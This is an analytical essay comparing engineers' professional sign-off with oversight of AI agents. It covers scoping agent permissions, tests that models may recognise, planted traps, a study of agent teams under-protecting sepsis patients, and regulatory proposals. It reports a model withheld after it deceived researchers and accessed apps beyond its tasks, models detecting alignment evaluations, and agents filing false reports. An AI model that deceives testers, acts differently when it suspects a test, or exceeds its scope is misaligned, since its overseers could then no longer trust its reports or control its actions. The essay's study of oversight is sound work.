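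Most of what engineers sign has no such checker. To confirm that a girder has no crack longer than 90 mm, someone has to look at the steel. Much AI research has no such checker either, because it rests on experiments. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports the company's claim that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. Anthropic adds that people supervise this work, and its estimate relies on ratings by its own models. If Claude chooses the experiment, runs it and interprets the result, a researcher who approves the final write-up is like an engineer who becomes involved only after the drone inspection is over. To check the result, the researcher could repeat the experiment, because reading the write-up would show only whether it is consistent with itself.

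### Signing for what an agent does

An inspection report has no effect until somebody acts on it. An AI agent acts by itself, so a payment or deletion may be impossible to reverse by the time a reviewer sees it. Whoever is responsible for an agent therefore has to do most of the oversight beforehand, by deciding what the agent may access and do. This decision can resemble an engineer's statement of scope. For example, a manager might sign off on letting a named version of the model edit certain files for one week, without access to email or permission to spend money.

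If an AI agent must request approval for every step, and 199 of its 200 daily requests are harmless, the person approving them is likely to become complacent, and any gain in safety would not last. It makes more sense to let the agent take easily reversible steps without approval and to require approval only for the others.

Scope was one of the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks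 without human help, where staying within scope matters most.

This expensive refusal is good evidence that a safety test can stop a commercial AI product. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and decided what counted as failing. Engineers can also review their own employer's work, and one employed by TxDOT may seal reports on TxDOT's own bridges. However, a licensing board can discipline that engineer whatever the department wants, and no such board oversees the people who decide whether to release an AI model.

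Declining to release a model is also less restrictive than closing a bridge, because the company can still use the model for its own coding and research.

Most people who build AI systems have no professional license that could be revoked. NCEES, the council of US engineering boards, introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it after 2019, by which time only 81 people had taken it. Someone who approves a dangerous release may be fired, and the company may have to pay damages, but nobody can bar that person from doing the same job elsewhere.

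People can learn of errors sooner with agents than with bridges, provided they don't rely on the agent to report them. The quiz players played with AI teammates that could answer without asking, and they could mute a teammate they didn't trust. They saw right and wrong answers within minutes, and eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on. But 73 percent of their muting decisions came later than the best moment, often after the AI had lost them points.

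An agent's owner may take much longer to learn that something has gone wrong, especially if the agent's own reports are false. A separate system should therefore record what the agent does by logging each command. In its policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers of the most capable models to disclose test results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis. Such disclosures would help everyone who signs for work done with the same model.

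### Tests that the model may recognize

The nuclear industry's blind trials assume that software behaves the same way in a test as in the field. This is a safe assumption for a crack detector, because it runs the same calculation on a photograph of a test girder as on a photograph of one in the field. A more general AI system, however, may suspect that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

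A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would in ordinary use, but the test can't establish this. It measures what the model does when a test seems possible, and more trials of the same kind only make that measurement more precise.

The sample-size arithmetic for cracks shows how much evidence is lost when testers discard trials in which a model seemed to suspect a test. If a model does nothing harmful in 299 independent trials, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it does harm in at most 1 percent of such situations. If only 4 percent of those trials show no sign of suspicion, about 12 remain, and the tester can say only that the rate is at most 22 percent, with the same confidence. Getting back to 299 would take about 7,500 trials. Even those would leave some doubt, because a model's written reasoning may not mention every suspicion, and the situations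 that raise none may be the easiest ones.

A tester can reduce the problem by building the trials from recorded work, with the same files, tools and untidy instructions that the model would meet in practice. The tester can also compare the trials in which the model mentioned being tested with those in which it didn't. If it behaved worse when it seemed unsuspecting, the overall score is too high. If there is no difference, the score deserves more trust, though a dozen trials would reveal only a large difference.

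Checks during ordinary use matter more for general AI systems than for crack detectors. A company could plant harmless traps in an agent's daily work, such as a password file that the task doesn't require, much as an owner plants known cracks among a reviewer's images. After release, it could keep the old level of human review on a random share of tasks and reduce review of the rest in stages, as regulators should for track inspection. A model might treat these checks as possible tests too and behave well as a result, which would be good as long as it couldn't tell the traps from real work.

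A qualification test also has to cover both the model version and what the system can access. A detector's surroundings hardly change, apart from the camera and the light, but an agent can be given access to new tools and data. Passing a test with access to a folder of drawings doesn't qualify an agent to use the company's email, where the same mistake can do much more damage.

### Naming a safety lead in a team of AI agents

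Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, and there is direct evidence about naming one member as responsible. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the main experiment, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient.

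No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, and that alone raised the average cost to $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

One agent on the team acted as project manager and divided the job among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases the team's program caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models.

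Much of the gap came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each coder worked on its own module. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they noticed the missed patients less often. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Across all five models, the single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and attempted a fix, 84 percent of that advantage disappeared.

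Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close it either. The most effective change was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a document of safety requirements. Together, these raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The lead alone added 26 points and the document alone 15, though the effect of each varied by model.

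The results were less consistent on other tasks. With a news recommender, where safety meant keeping misinformation out of the top 50 articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the best remedy only partly worked on Opus 4.6. For consulting proposals, the researchers put an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, and the team running on Opus 4.1, the oldest model, then scored higher for ethics than a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they used the single agent's behavior as the standard, which makes sense only if the single agent makes good choices.

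Making every member responsible for the whole system changed little, while giving one member that responsibility and the means to carry it out changed a lot. Both results matter for sign-off rules. Nobody tests bridge inspections this way, but the work was also divided on the Washington Bridge, where five firms carried out nine inspections, some of them covering only particular parts of the bridge.

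The AI safety lead had no license or other personal stake to lose, so the improvement must have come from its instructions and authority. People might still check less carefully without a license to lose, since they get tired and want to go home. The result also doesn't settle who would be responsible for the lead's decisions. If the lead runs on the same model as the coders, it may share their blind spots. A person still has to decide whether its approval is enough.

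### Proposals that resemble sign-off

NSPE made the most literal proposal, in comments to the US agency then preparing a framework for managing AI risk. It called for a licensed engineer or other certified person to take part in AI development and make the decisions about protecting the public. That person would have authority to approve or reject the methods of a particular AI project and, if licensed, a personal stake in the decision. The proposal is weakest on competence, because an engineering license is little evidence that its holder understands how a language model might deceive its testers, so the certification would have to test for that.

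Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a modest requirement given how poorly warnings and incentives have countered that bias in experiments. A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require the overseer to sign, and its fines are aimed at organizations.

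These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes safety components used in managing road traffic, and a court could read that to include or exclude software for inspecting road bridges, such as a crack detector. A general coding agent isn't on the list unless its developer intends it for a listed use.

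Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined the broadest plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The legislation he proposed would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the overall pace of development. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), a company would have to assess the risks whenever it started to develop a new model or wanted to use one internally. A federal agency or a government-licensed body would do the auditing, and the embedded evaluators would have "employee-like access". The government could block models that became much more capable without matching improvements in safety.

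| Proposal | Who checks | When | What they can refuse | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | A licensed engineer or certified person | During development | The methods of an AI project | A license, if they hold one |
| Article 14 | A person chosen by the organization using the system | While the system is in use | A single output, or continued operation | Nothing under the Act itself |
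| Amodei's plan | A federal agency or licensed auditor, and embedded evaluators | From the start of development | The government can block a model | Presumably the auditor's license |

The embedded evaluators come closest to responsible charge, since they would see the work in progress and not just a finished report. Covering internal use also closes the gap left when a company withholds a model from release but keeps working with it. Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to help develop more capable ones.

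Drafters can easily leave out an evaluator's power to refuse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a framework that would require a government evaluation before each release but would not let the evaluator block the release. If the evaluation took too long, the developer could go ahead without it. Under a similar rule for bridges, an owner could open the road if the engineer took too long to inspect it. The institute added that, with only about five leading labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

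Amodei argued in June that governments should block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Reversal works for a model that runs only on its developer's computers but not for one whose files anyone can download, so a check on the second kind has to come before release.

Others doubt that the industry should have so much say in the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's earlier essay by asking whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Government-licensed outside evaluators would answer part of this objection, and more of it if the developer had no part in choosing them.

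### Whether the signer only absorbs the blame

All these proposals put a person near the machine, and that person may be blamed for things they couldn't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft.

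A later case fits the pattern less neatly. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and that software wasn't designed to alert the driver. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was careless, but Uber was also careless in designing a system that depended on a person staying alert for hours with almost nothing to do.

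Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. On this view, Article 14 could make a bad system easier to sell, because the seller can point to the person assigned to stop it.

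Engineering rules offer a partial answer because they are supposed to tie blame to control. Engineers aren't allowed to seal work if they came in after it was done or couldn't change it. The inspector whom Arkansas dismissed over a crack in the Hernando de Soto Bridge had gone there to look for cracks and could have reported it. The reviewer with 15 hours of code to read in a day is more like Elish's pilots. The causation test in negligence law partly separates the two cases, but employers and newspapers don't apply it before deciding whom to blame.

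Sign-off is useful only to the extent that the signer is free to refuse, and that freedom can be limited. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. An employee whose refusal would delay the company that long will feel pressure to sign, whatever the job description says. A signer should therefore be able to take a refusal to someone outside the company, as North Carolina requires engineers to do when an employer's decision endangers the public.

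Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify the choice, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review. Planting errors and counting how many reviewers catch could provide some of that evidence. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the faults that a company plants in AI-written code, the company can't present their review as a safeguard against the other 70 percent, and shouldn't discipline a reviewer for missing a fault that most reviewers would have missed.

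Sign-off rules can separate blame from financial liability. The person who signs can risk their license or job while the company that sells or uses the system pays for the damage, as engineering firms and their insurers usually do for their employees. The signer then has a reason to be careful without being liable for a loss they could never pay.

Outsiders can also count how many releases a company's named safety officer has refused. If the officer has approved several hundred and refused none, either all the releases were good or the officer was unable to refuse one, and a regulator with access to the files should find out which.
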